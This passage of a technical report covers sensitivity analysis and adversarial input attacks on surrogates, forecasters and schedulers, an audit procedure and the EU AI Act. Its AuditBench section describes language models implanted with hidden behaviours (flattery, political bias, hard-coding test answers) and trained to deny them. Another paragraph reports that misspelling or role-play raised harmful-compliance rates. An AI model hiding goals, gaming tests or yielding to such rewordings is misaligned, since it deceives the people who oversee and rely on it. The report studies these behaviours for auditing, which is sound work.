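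To compare the map with the search, the study counted how often successful attacks used each input. The correlation between these counts and the column lengths was 0.99 for S-DeepONet, 0.57 for NOMAD and 0.50 for MIMONet. A few large values near the end of the heat sequence dominate the 0.99 correlation, so it shows that the peaks coincide but provides little evidence about whether the map ranks the other inputs correctly.

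For POD-DeepONet the correlation was −0.47, but it covers only the 100 heat inputs, whose column lengths are around 10⁻¹². When the search could alter just one input, it always chose the inlet speed or the inlet temperature, which account for practically all the sensitivity in the map. When it could alter more, no useful inputs remained, so it chose the others almost at random. The negative correlation is therefore not evidence against the map.

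An attack that follows gradients can do badly even where a gradient map is right. In a separate comparison, projected gradient descent succeeded on at most 6% of cases for POD-DeepONet, compared with 34% for the search. The study attributes this to the surrogate's uninformative gradients. But the map had already identified the input that matters, and an auditor could have tried both ends of that input's range in two runs. On NOMAD with ten inputs, the gradient attack did better than the search, succeeding on 82% of cases compared with 66%.

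### Concentration and magnitude together

The concentration of sensitivity alone doesn't predict which surrogate is easiest to attack. POD-DeepONet has the lowest d_eff by far, but S-DeepONet was much more vulnerable once the search could alter three inputs. According to the study, this is because vulnerability depends on both how concentrated the sensitivity is and how large it is.

A rough calculation, not in the study, can test this account. Because Q ≤ mS, the largest column length, m, is at least Q/S, which equals S/d_eff. S is 102 times the mean column length, so the lower bounds on m are about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.019 for S-DeepONet, 0.0073 for MIMONet and 0.0072 for NOMAD. The one-input success rates of 24.5%, 17.1%, 9.4% and 8.6% fall in the same order.

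Two problems weaken this agreement. The 95% confidence intervals for MIMONet and NOMAD overlap almost entirely (6.2–14.1% and 5.6–13.0%), so the search didn't clearly separate them. The study also labels the same four sensitivity figures as mean column lengths in one table and as √Q in another. If they are √Q, the lower limit on the largest column is √Q/√d_eff, and POD-DeepONet ranks last by that limit even though its one-input success rate was the highest.

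The same four numbers do not correctly rank the three-input results, where S-DeepONet rises to 94.5% and POD-DeepONet barely changes. This is unsurprising, because each number describes the effect of altering one input. Suppose each surrogate's sensitivity S is spread evenly over d_eff inputs and the inputs' effects add up. Altering k inputs then has an effect of S × min(k, d_eff)/d_eff.

| Surrogate | Estimated effect, three inputs | Search success | Estimated effect, ten inputs | Search success |
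|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 0.056 | 94.5% | 0.082 | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 0.031 | 25.2% | 0.031 | 29.6% |
| MIMONet | 0.022 | 13.1% | 0.073 | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 0.022 | 22.6% | 0.072 | 62.3% |

The extended estimate matches S-DeepONet's jump and POD-DeepONet's plateau. The search results also make the jump plausible, because altering one input moved S-DeepONet's prediction by more than 10% in every test case, so altering three such inputs together could move it by more than 30%. The estimate can't explain why NOMAD was so much more vulnerable than MIMONet, since their maps are nearly identical. Five-input attacks also succeeded slightly more often on POD-DeepONet than on MIMONet, contrary to the estimate. The calculation uses results that were already known and covers only four networks, so it needs a test on new ones. The study also reports inconsistent success rates for MIMONet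 with three inputs, 13.1% in one place and 20.4% in another.

### Sensitive models and sensitive physics

A large change in the prediction doesn't always mean that the surrogate is faulty. The inlet speed ranges from 4.0 to 5.0 metres per second, and the search could replace a reading of 5.0 with 4.25. A perfect simulator would also predict much slower flow from that false reading. The study proves that a surrogate must share the true system's sensitivity if it closely matches both the true fields and their derivatives.

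The auditor can distinguish the two causes by running the original simulation on the same false inputs. If the simulation's output changes as much as the surrogate's, the remedy is to protect the sensor, because retraining could reduce the sensitivity only by making the surrogate less accurate.

S-DeepONet probably does have a fault of its own. The most damaging changes to its input clustered at the last few of the 100 heat values, which the network processes just before it forms its prediction. There is no obvious physical reason for those few points to govern the whole flow. In a test of one-input attacks computed for S-DeepONet, 83% passed the 30% threshold on S-DeepONet, but only 2% to 6% did so on the other three surrogates. A sensitivity map of one surrogate may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both model the same device.

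A simple check that the output stays within three standard deviations of its normal range would miss every successful one-input attack but catch every successful three-input attack on S-DeepONet. The change that worked most reliably after the first input was therefore also easy to notice.

### From forecast errors to decisions

Several studies have traced altered inputs through a model to a decision. Most of the attacks were designed to distort the prediction, not to make the decision more harmful, so the results show whether prediction error is an adequate proxy for harm.

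In the 2019 experiments by Chen and colleagues on Swiss electricity demand, larger forecast errors generally did more harm, but the harm wasn't proportional to the error. When forecasts were too high, the extra cost stayed small until the scheduler switched to a different set of generators. On some days it then jumped to four or five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000. Forecasts that were too low caused power cuts and left the system with generators that couldn't raise their output fast enough.

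A closer comparison is between two ways of finding the harmful temperature changes. One used a copy of the forecaster trained on past data, and the other estimated gradients from queries. The query method caused larger errors in all three forecasters tested. In the ten-week test, it caused power cuts on three more days than the copy did, but violations of the generators' ramping limits on three fewer (60 days, compared with 63). Differences of three days could be chance, but forecast error clearly didn't predict which method did more harm.

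*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) then added a 14-bus transmission network and let the simulated attacker alter the forecasts for only some of the loads. An attacker who knew the network chose loads near lines and plants close to their limits, while an attacker without that knowledge chose loads at random.

With temperature changes of up to 5°F, the informed attacker could cause power cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days. Altering the forecast for a single load was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker choosing loads at random also caused cuts, but had to alter the forecasts for more loads. Both attackers had the same temperature limits, so the informed attacker's advantage came from knowing where the network had little spare capacity. Chevalier and Wheeler's search for the smallest demand change that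 leaves no feasible plan depends on the same information.

Spare capacity is even scarcer after a blackout, when operators restore a grid piece by piece. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated this on a 123-node test network split into four microgrids (small sections that can run alone). A planning program used demand forecasts to decide which loads to reconnect at each stage, and a second program checked whether the plan would work at the actual demand.

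The forecasters took in 72 hours of weather data. Chao and colleagues used gradients to pick the few entries with the most influence on the forecast, and compared the result with a standard gradient attack on 72 entries. Altering ten chosen entries raised the forecast error more than the standard attack did for every building type and both forecasters. Ranking inputs by gradient therefore did identify the ones that mattered most to the forecast. The effect on restoration varied much more:

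| Microgrid | Chosen entries needed for failure | Demand left without power | Result of the 72-entry attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no failure | none | no failure |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% | 21.3% without power |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% | no failure |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% | 86.3% without power |

Microgrid 4 shows why forecast error was a poor guide to harm. At the first stage, a forecast error of 21 kW caused no harm because the generators had room to adjust. At the second stage, the plan failed when actual demand was 2,844 kW, only 22 kW above the forecast. By then, limits on how fast the generators could change their output had taken effect. The alteration hadn't changed the order in which the planner reconnected the loads, so an audit that checked only that order would have found nothing wrong.

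That gap of 22 kW is less than 1% of demand and smaller than the Swiss forecasters' ordinary error, so a plan with so little margin might fail without any attacker. The standard attack also follows gradients, so comparing the two attacks doesn't show how often random errors of the same size would have caused a failure. The stated number of altered entries may also be too low, because the published algorithm picks entries again in every round without undoing earlier changes, and the total can exceed the number chosen per round.

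### When the shape of the error matters more than its size

In Kortmann and Cramer's factory-scheduling experiments, forecast error and harm both rose as the input changes grew within each kind of attack. But of the two attacks, the one that distorted the forecast more did less harm. The amount of the solution that changed was a better guide to harm. An optimal plan in a linear program lies at a corner of the set of feasible plans, and a list of variables called the basis identifies that corner. The more harmful attack replaced more of the basis, consistent with its higher cost.

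Kortmann and Cramer also simulated four kinds of electrolysis plant, which save money by running when electricity is cheap. They judged that a person could overlook input changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations. With changes of that size, every plant kept more than 90% of its savings. The table shows the losses from the more harmful attack in November 2024.

| Plant | Monthly savings without attack | Loss at 0.1 standard deviations | Loss at 0.5 standard deviations |
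|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Making the change five times as large multiplied the losses by 13 to 24. A first-order effect would have grown fivefold and a second-order effect 25-fold, so the losses grew more like a second-order effect, as regret does in a smooth problem. An auditor who measured the harm from the small change and scaled it up in proportion would have underestimated the harm from the larger change by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8.

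The attack's effect also depended on the season. Kortmann and Cramer retrained the forecaster for each month of 2024 and repeated the more harmful attack on a flexible model plant. In summer, some of the savings remained even under the largest changes, because strong solar generation gives the daily price curve a shape that the attack could not easily reverse. In winter, the savings fell to around zero. A sensitivity map made in summer could therefore be misleading in winter.

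For vehicles, the choice of error measure can distort the sensitivity map. Gibson and colleagues scored each input of two path predictors by how much, in percent, altering it raised the prediction error, the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. Altering a vehicle's recorded movements raised the error by an average of 17,200% in Trajectron++ and about 12,600% in AgentFormer. But each alteration was half the input's full range, or 40 metres for a position. Both predictors also start the predicted path from the latest position, so altering that position shifts the whole path.

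This dominance disappeared when Gibson and colleagues left the starting point of Trajectron++ unaltered. The median increase in error was 83.4% when they altered the recorded movements and 85.5% when they altered the road map, which the predictor receives as an image. A much smaller change to the map, 0.01 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, raised the median error by about 17% to 18% in both predictors.

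Percentage increases in error also make accurate predictions look fragile. In one pair of examples, a faint change to the road map raised AgentFormer's error by 975%, from 0.097 to 1.043 metres. A change of the same size raised Trajectron++'s error by only 257%, from 1.34 to 4.785 metres, but that increase was more than three times as large in metres. Error in metres is also an incomplete measure of danger, because a predicted path that wrongly enters the car's own lane can trigger braking, while an equally large error in the other direction may have no effect.

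In the planning test, a false velocity made a following car stop abruptly, which shows that a prediction error can cause braking. To find out whether larger errors generally cause worse driving, a study would have to run many altered predictions through the same planner and compare each one's error with the resulting braking or loss of clearance.

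## Using sensitivity analysis in a pre-deployment audit

To approve or reject a policy before deployment, an auditor needs to know which input directions it is most sensitive to, which input changes are realistic, and how much harm is acceptable. The auditor also has to check the sensitivity analysis's predictions by running the whole system. The steps below put this work in order, and each produces a written output that a second auditor can check.

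| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| 1. List who or what can alter each input, and by how much | The perturbation budget |
| 2. Choose the harm to measure and the most that is acceptable | A harm formula and a pass rule |
| 3. Compute the composed system's most sensitive directions for that harm | A ranked list, with the harm predicted at the full budget |
| 4. Run those changes through the real system, at several sizes and with both signs | Measured harm beside predicted harm |
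| 5. Try random changes and a search that uses no derivatives, within the same budget | The worst change that each method finds |
| 6. Look for failures outside the budget, such as missing data or wrong units | A list of failures and the system's response to each |
| 7. Repair the system and repeat steps 3 to 6 | A second set of results, tied to one version of the system |

The first two steps come before any testing, because an auditor who has already seen the results can easily choose a budget or limit that the system happens to meet. If a repair adds new inputs, the auditor has to go back to step 1.

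### An audit of the two-region scheduler

Suppose a power company wants to deploy the two-region scheduler. The company owns region 1's thermometer, which can drift by up to two degrees. Region 2's temperature comes from an outside weather service. The company rejects this reading if it differs from a neighbouring station's by more than a degree, so a fault or an attacker can shift it by about one degree unnoticed. The perturbation budget is therefore two degrees either way for x1 and one for x2.

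The audit measures harm as regret. Region 1's plant can change its output at once, but region 2's can't change within the hour, and each unserved MWh costs $1,000. The company can absorb losses of $100,000 a year from bad readings and expects them in at most 200 hours a year, so it sets a regret limit of $500 an hour. The scheduler passes if no test exceeds that limit. If the derivative-free search finds a change more than 10% worse than the map's, the auditor must explain the difference before relying on the map.

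Regret has a kink at zero error, so the auditor needs the slope on each side. If region 2's reading, x2, is too low, each degree of error adds the $900 of regret worked out earlier. If it is too high, each degree adds $80 because the $100 plant produces power that the $20 plant could have supplied. Errors in x1 add no regret. The map therefore predicts that the worst change is to lower x2 by one degree. An auditor who followed the gradient of planned cost, (60, 100), would have raised both readings, which causes a regret of only $80.

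Step 6 turns up two failures that the company's data check misses:

- On a day when region 2 is at 30°C, the weather feed drops out, and the software fills the gap with a zero after the check has run. The forecast falls to 25 MW, the scheduler leaves region 2's plant off, and 5 MW goes unserved.
- The weather service starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit for both stations. They still agree with each other, but a reading of 86 raises the forecast to 111 MW. No plan can meet that, and the software responds by leaving region 2's plant off.

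The company then makes two repairs. It always schedules 1 MW more from region 2's plant than the forecast requires. It also switches to a second weather service, accurate to within a degree, whenever a reading is missing or physically impossible.

| Test | Regret, original system | Regret, repaired system |
|---|---|---|
| Worst change predicted by the map | $900 (x2 down 1) | $160 (x2 up 1) |
| The same change, run through the system | $900 | $160 |
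| Average of random changes | $245 | $80 |
| Worst change found by the search | $900 | $160 |
| Lost reading | $4,500 | at most $160 |
| Reading in Fahrenheit | $4,500 | at most $160 |

The original scheduler fails and the repaired one passes. But the second weather service is a new input. If both services buy their data from the same supplier, one fault could affect both, so the company has to rule this out before it relies on the result.

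Random testing alone would have done almost as well on a system with only two inputs, since the worst of 100 random changes would typically cost about $880.

### Why a pass rule needs a harm model

An auditor can't tell from derivatives whether $500 is the right limit. Suppose region 2 contains a hospital and an unserved MWh costs $10,000. The forecaster, the scheduler and their Jacobians stay the same, but lowering x2 by one degree now causes a regret of $9,900. An auditor who instead limited the size of a Jacobian or a singular value would judge the two situations equally safe.

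A harm model also has to include how often each failure happens. An hour of lost readings costs five times as much as an hour of one-degree errors. But if the feed fails for one hour a year, the company loses $4,500, while 200 hours of one-degree errors could cost it $180,000. A company worried only about accidents should fix the one-degree errors first.

Frequencies are much less useful against an attacker, who can choose when and how often to act. Someone who can cut the weather feed could do so on the hottest day of the year, or every day. For deliberate changes, the limit should apply both to the worst single case and to the worst total an attacker could cause before anyone noticed.

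### Responsiveness audits

A policy can also do harm by reacting too little. A forecaster that ignored region 2's temperature would cause no regret when that reading was wrong, so it would pass every test in the table, but it would leave region 2 short of power on hot days.

*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) tests for both kinds of failure using only black-box access. The auditor first describes the changes a person can make. Some inputs can't change, some can move in only one direction, and some must change together. For example, a person whose record shows no earlier arrests can't have an earlier felony arrest. A change can also have random side effects, as when an account that posts more often also posts more links. The responsiveness of a prediction is the probability that a randomly chosen feasible change, with its side effects, leads to a target output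 such as loan approval.

To estimate responsiveness, the auditor draws feasible changes at random, runs the model on each and counts the successes. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated searches from random starting points. If 29 random changes all fail, the auditor can conclude that responsiveness is below 10%, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong. Concluding that it is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on how many inputs the model has.

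Cheon and colleagues checked the method on a credit data set small enough to list every feasible change. With 30 samples per prediction, the average error in estimated responsiveness was 4.4%. The test detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions and raised false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

Their most serious example of a model responding too little comes from criminal justice. They trained models on records of 29,400 people in New York State to predict who would be rearrested within three years of release. They then tested whether people could change the prediction by clearing their criminal history or taking part in more programmes. For 17.3% of the people the model predicted would be rearrested, almost no such change altered the prediction.

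To find the cause, Cheon and colleagues relaxed one restriction at a time. Responsiveness rose most when they let age at release or the record of drug abuse change, so the model was relying on these inputs instead of criminal history. They also cite a Pennsylvania risk score that predicted reoffending for every male defendant under 21, regardless of his criminal history. Outside experts had periodically audited that score without noticing this.

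In bot detection, the problem is a detector that is too sensitive to its inputs, because the operator of a fake account can change the account's behaviour to look human. Cheon and colleagues used four methods to select the best detector from a pool of up to 901 models. The last column gives each selected model's AUROC on new data.

| How they chose the model | Predictions the check found easy to game | Predictions actually easy to game | AUROC |
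|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on gaming | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Only inputs that an account can't change | 0% | 0% | 0.570 |
| Limit based on a simplified set of changes | 0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Limit based on the exact set of changes | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

The third row shows how step 1 of the procedure can go wrong. A convenient but inaccurate description of the feasible changes made a vulnerable model look perfectly safe. The exact description led to a much more robust model without any special training, though it was slightly less accurate. When experts disagree about which changes are feasible, Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under each plausible description.

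They also measured how often four small language models complied with harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest rate on the original wording, 22.7%, but misspelling the requests raised it by 31.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B started at 27.7%, and its rate changed by less than two points under misspelling, role-play and translation into Chinese or French. A buyer who tested only the original wording would have chosen OLMo 2, the less reliable of the two.

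Responsiveness measures how many feasible changes work, so a low value doesn't rule out manipulation. If 5% of feasible changes fool a bot detector, an operator who tries 20 at random has a 64% chance of success, and one who learns which changes work needs only one try. Conversely, a rejected borrower may have a few routes to approval but be unable to afford any of them. An auditor should add a worst-case search when the concern is manipulation, and report the cheapest successful change when the concern is access to credit.

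*Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, describes this approach as a type of sensitivity analysis. An ordinary model is good enough if its lack or excess of response is negligible, but if it is material, the developer may have to redesign the model or the institution may have to change its policy. A pass rule should therefore set both a minimum response to inputs that ought to matter and a maximum response to those that shouldn't. For the power company, the minimum might be that the forecast for region 2 rises by at least 0.9 MW per degree.

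### AuditBench and the use of evidence

The power company knew which harm to look for, but the auditor of a language model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this harder task, built from 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

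Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. They reported that the document-trained models at first admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and that the stronger method cut this to about 2%.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model. The agent could chat normally with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

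| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model that writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's hidden states toward honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools require no access to the model's internals. The helper model was decisive because it produced many varied tests without the agent having to devise them. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never used it.

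The white-box tools gave mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Some tools helped a great deal with particular behaviours. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, although two of the black-box tools with helpers reached 15 of 16.

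An agent can get useful evidence from a tool and still fail in its investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features connected with competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads.

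These results don't show that sensitivity maps fail, because none of the white-box tools computed the gradient of a chosen harm with respect to the input. The agent also had to guess an unknown behaviour, whereas a sensitivity audit starts from a known harm and measures how easily input changes can cause it. The behaviours came from narrow training on a single base model, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better.

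The benchmark shows that a tool can produce accurate evidence without helping anyone reach the right conclusion. Developers of sensitivity tools should therefore give some auditors the sensitivity map and others only ordinary tests, and compare how many planted faults each group finds. The success of the helper models also suggests that a map would be more useful as a set of altered inputs, with the resulting decisions and harm already worked out, than as a list of singular vectors.

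### Access to weights, solver and logs

A full sensitivity audit draws on three parts of the system:

- The model's weights, or a service that computes gradients from them, let the auditor find a sensitive direction without querying every input separately.
- The solver provides the dual variables and tolerances, and lets the auditor see what happens when no plan exists.
- The logs show the operating points and input errors that the system actually meets.

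A new system has no logs yet, so the auditor can use logs from the system it replaces, or ask for a trial in which the new policy makes decisions that nobody acts on. The logs should cover all seasons, because the price-forecasting attack on factory schedules did much more damage in winter than in summer.

The case for white-box access is strongest when a system has many inputs, when gradient masking is likely, or when a rare internal state could cause serious harm. Cyberey and colleagues add that vendors may train a model to do well on the tests they expect without fixing the underlying fault. Vendors have a harder time preparing for an auditor who can compute new directions for each version or who keeps some tests secret.

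A developer can reasonably object that auditors might leak the weights, that logs contain personal data, and that white-box work takes up engineers' time. A developer could also argue that black-box access is enough, since black-box tools did best in AuditBench and responsiveness audits need only black-box access. This last objection is persuasive for small systems. For example, an auditor can estimate the derivatives of a credit model with 20 numerical inputs using only 40 queries at each operating point. Queries alone leave much more unexamined in an image model with 150,000 inputs, or in a language model whose input wording can vary without limit.

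The developer can address the first objection by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the auditor submit calculations to run there, one of the intermediate levels of access that Casper and colleagues describe. The developer could also run the solver for the auditor and remove names from the logs.

### Disclosure

An attacker can also use a sensitivity map to choose which inputs to alter. Dual variables and Farkas certificates show where a system has little spare capacity, and this knowledge gave the informed attacker its advantage on the 14-bus power network.

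Keeping the sensitivity map secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can estimate gradients from queries or compute directions on a similar model. Secrecy can still delay attackers, so the auditor should give the full map to the people who can repair the system and publish it only after they have done so. A public summary could give the version tested, the perturbation budget, the harm measure, the pass rule and the worst harm found, but leave out the exact direction and operating point of any remaining failure.

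The balance is different when the people a policy judges can change its inputs. Rejected borrowers have a legitimate interest in knowing which changes would get them a loan, even though the same information helps people who want to fake those changes. In the field experiment in Kenya, a model that accounted for manipulation lost much less from disclosure than standard models did. This supports designing such a policy on the assumption that people will learn how it works.

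### When a map expires

A map describes one version of a system under one set of conditions. It can go out of date when the developer retrains the model or retunes the solver, or when conditions change while the software stays the same. Suppose the power company builds a line big enough that it never fills. The gradient of planned cost is then (60, 20) in every hour. The old shared direction, (0.63, 0.78), now achieves only 71% of the greatest possible average squared effect, and region 1's thermometer replaces region 2's as the most important.

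The 71% is a value of the quotient that Korkmaz used to compare a policy's sensitive directions across sets of episodes. The auditor can recompute this quotient after every change as a quick test of whether a map is out of date. A low value means the old direction is no longer the main one, but a high value is not enough to renew the approval, because the top eigenvalue may have grown or a distant failure may have appeared. The auditor should also retest the worst input changes and listed faults from the last audit, and run a new search that doesn't start from the old map.

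### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In July 2026, the EU amended the act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged but delays when it applies (Council of the EU, 2026). The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

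Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up version of the act. Under Article 15, these providers will have to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and able to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't mention gradients or sensitivity maps, so a provider may use this kind of analysis as evidence but doesn't have to.

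Article 9 is closer to the procedure in this section, in which the auditor should choose the harm and the limit first. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The act leaves the numbers to the provider, who needs a harm model to justify them. A probabilistic threshold suits random faults better than deliberate attacks, so the provider should add a worst-case limit for attacks.

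Under Article 13, the instructions given to organisations that use a high-risk system must include how robust it proved in testing and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect that robustness. If an audit found that a one-degree error in a single reading could cut off customers, the instructions would be a natural place to report it.

According to Osborne Clarke, the act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, and to give authorities access to them on a reasoned request. Six months of logs could miss a whole season, so a provider whose system depends on the weather should keep them for longer. Authorities must treat what they receive as confidential, which partly addresses developers' worries about trade secrets.

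A company that puts its name on another company's high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. In the Council of the EU text, the amended Article 25 is more specific about the access this company gets. The original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give it targeted technical access for testing. This could help a company that buys a forecaster and sells it as part of a scheduler, though the text doesn't guarantee access to weights.

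Providers may be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements without computing any sensitive directions. A system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting those requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

*Article 55* covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. It has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing. The 2026 amendments didn't change this wording. As with Article 15, a provider could use sensitivity analysis to choose its tests, but Article 55 doesn't require it.

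Technical standards may eventually give a more detailed answer. A system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the part of the act that the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on providers' quality management, had been published by then, and the others were still in development. Until a robustness standard is published, providers have no official test for whether a sensitivity audit is good enough evidence. Requirements from outside the AI Act may also apply, so a lender's auditor, for example, should check the model-risk rules that apply to the bank and any technical standards it has adopted, such as ISO/IEC 24029.
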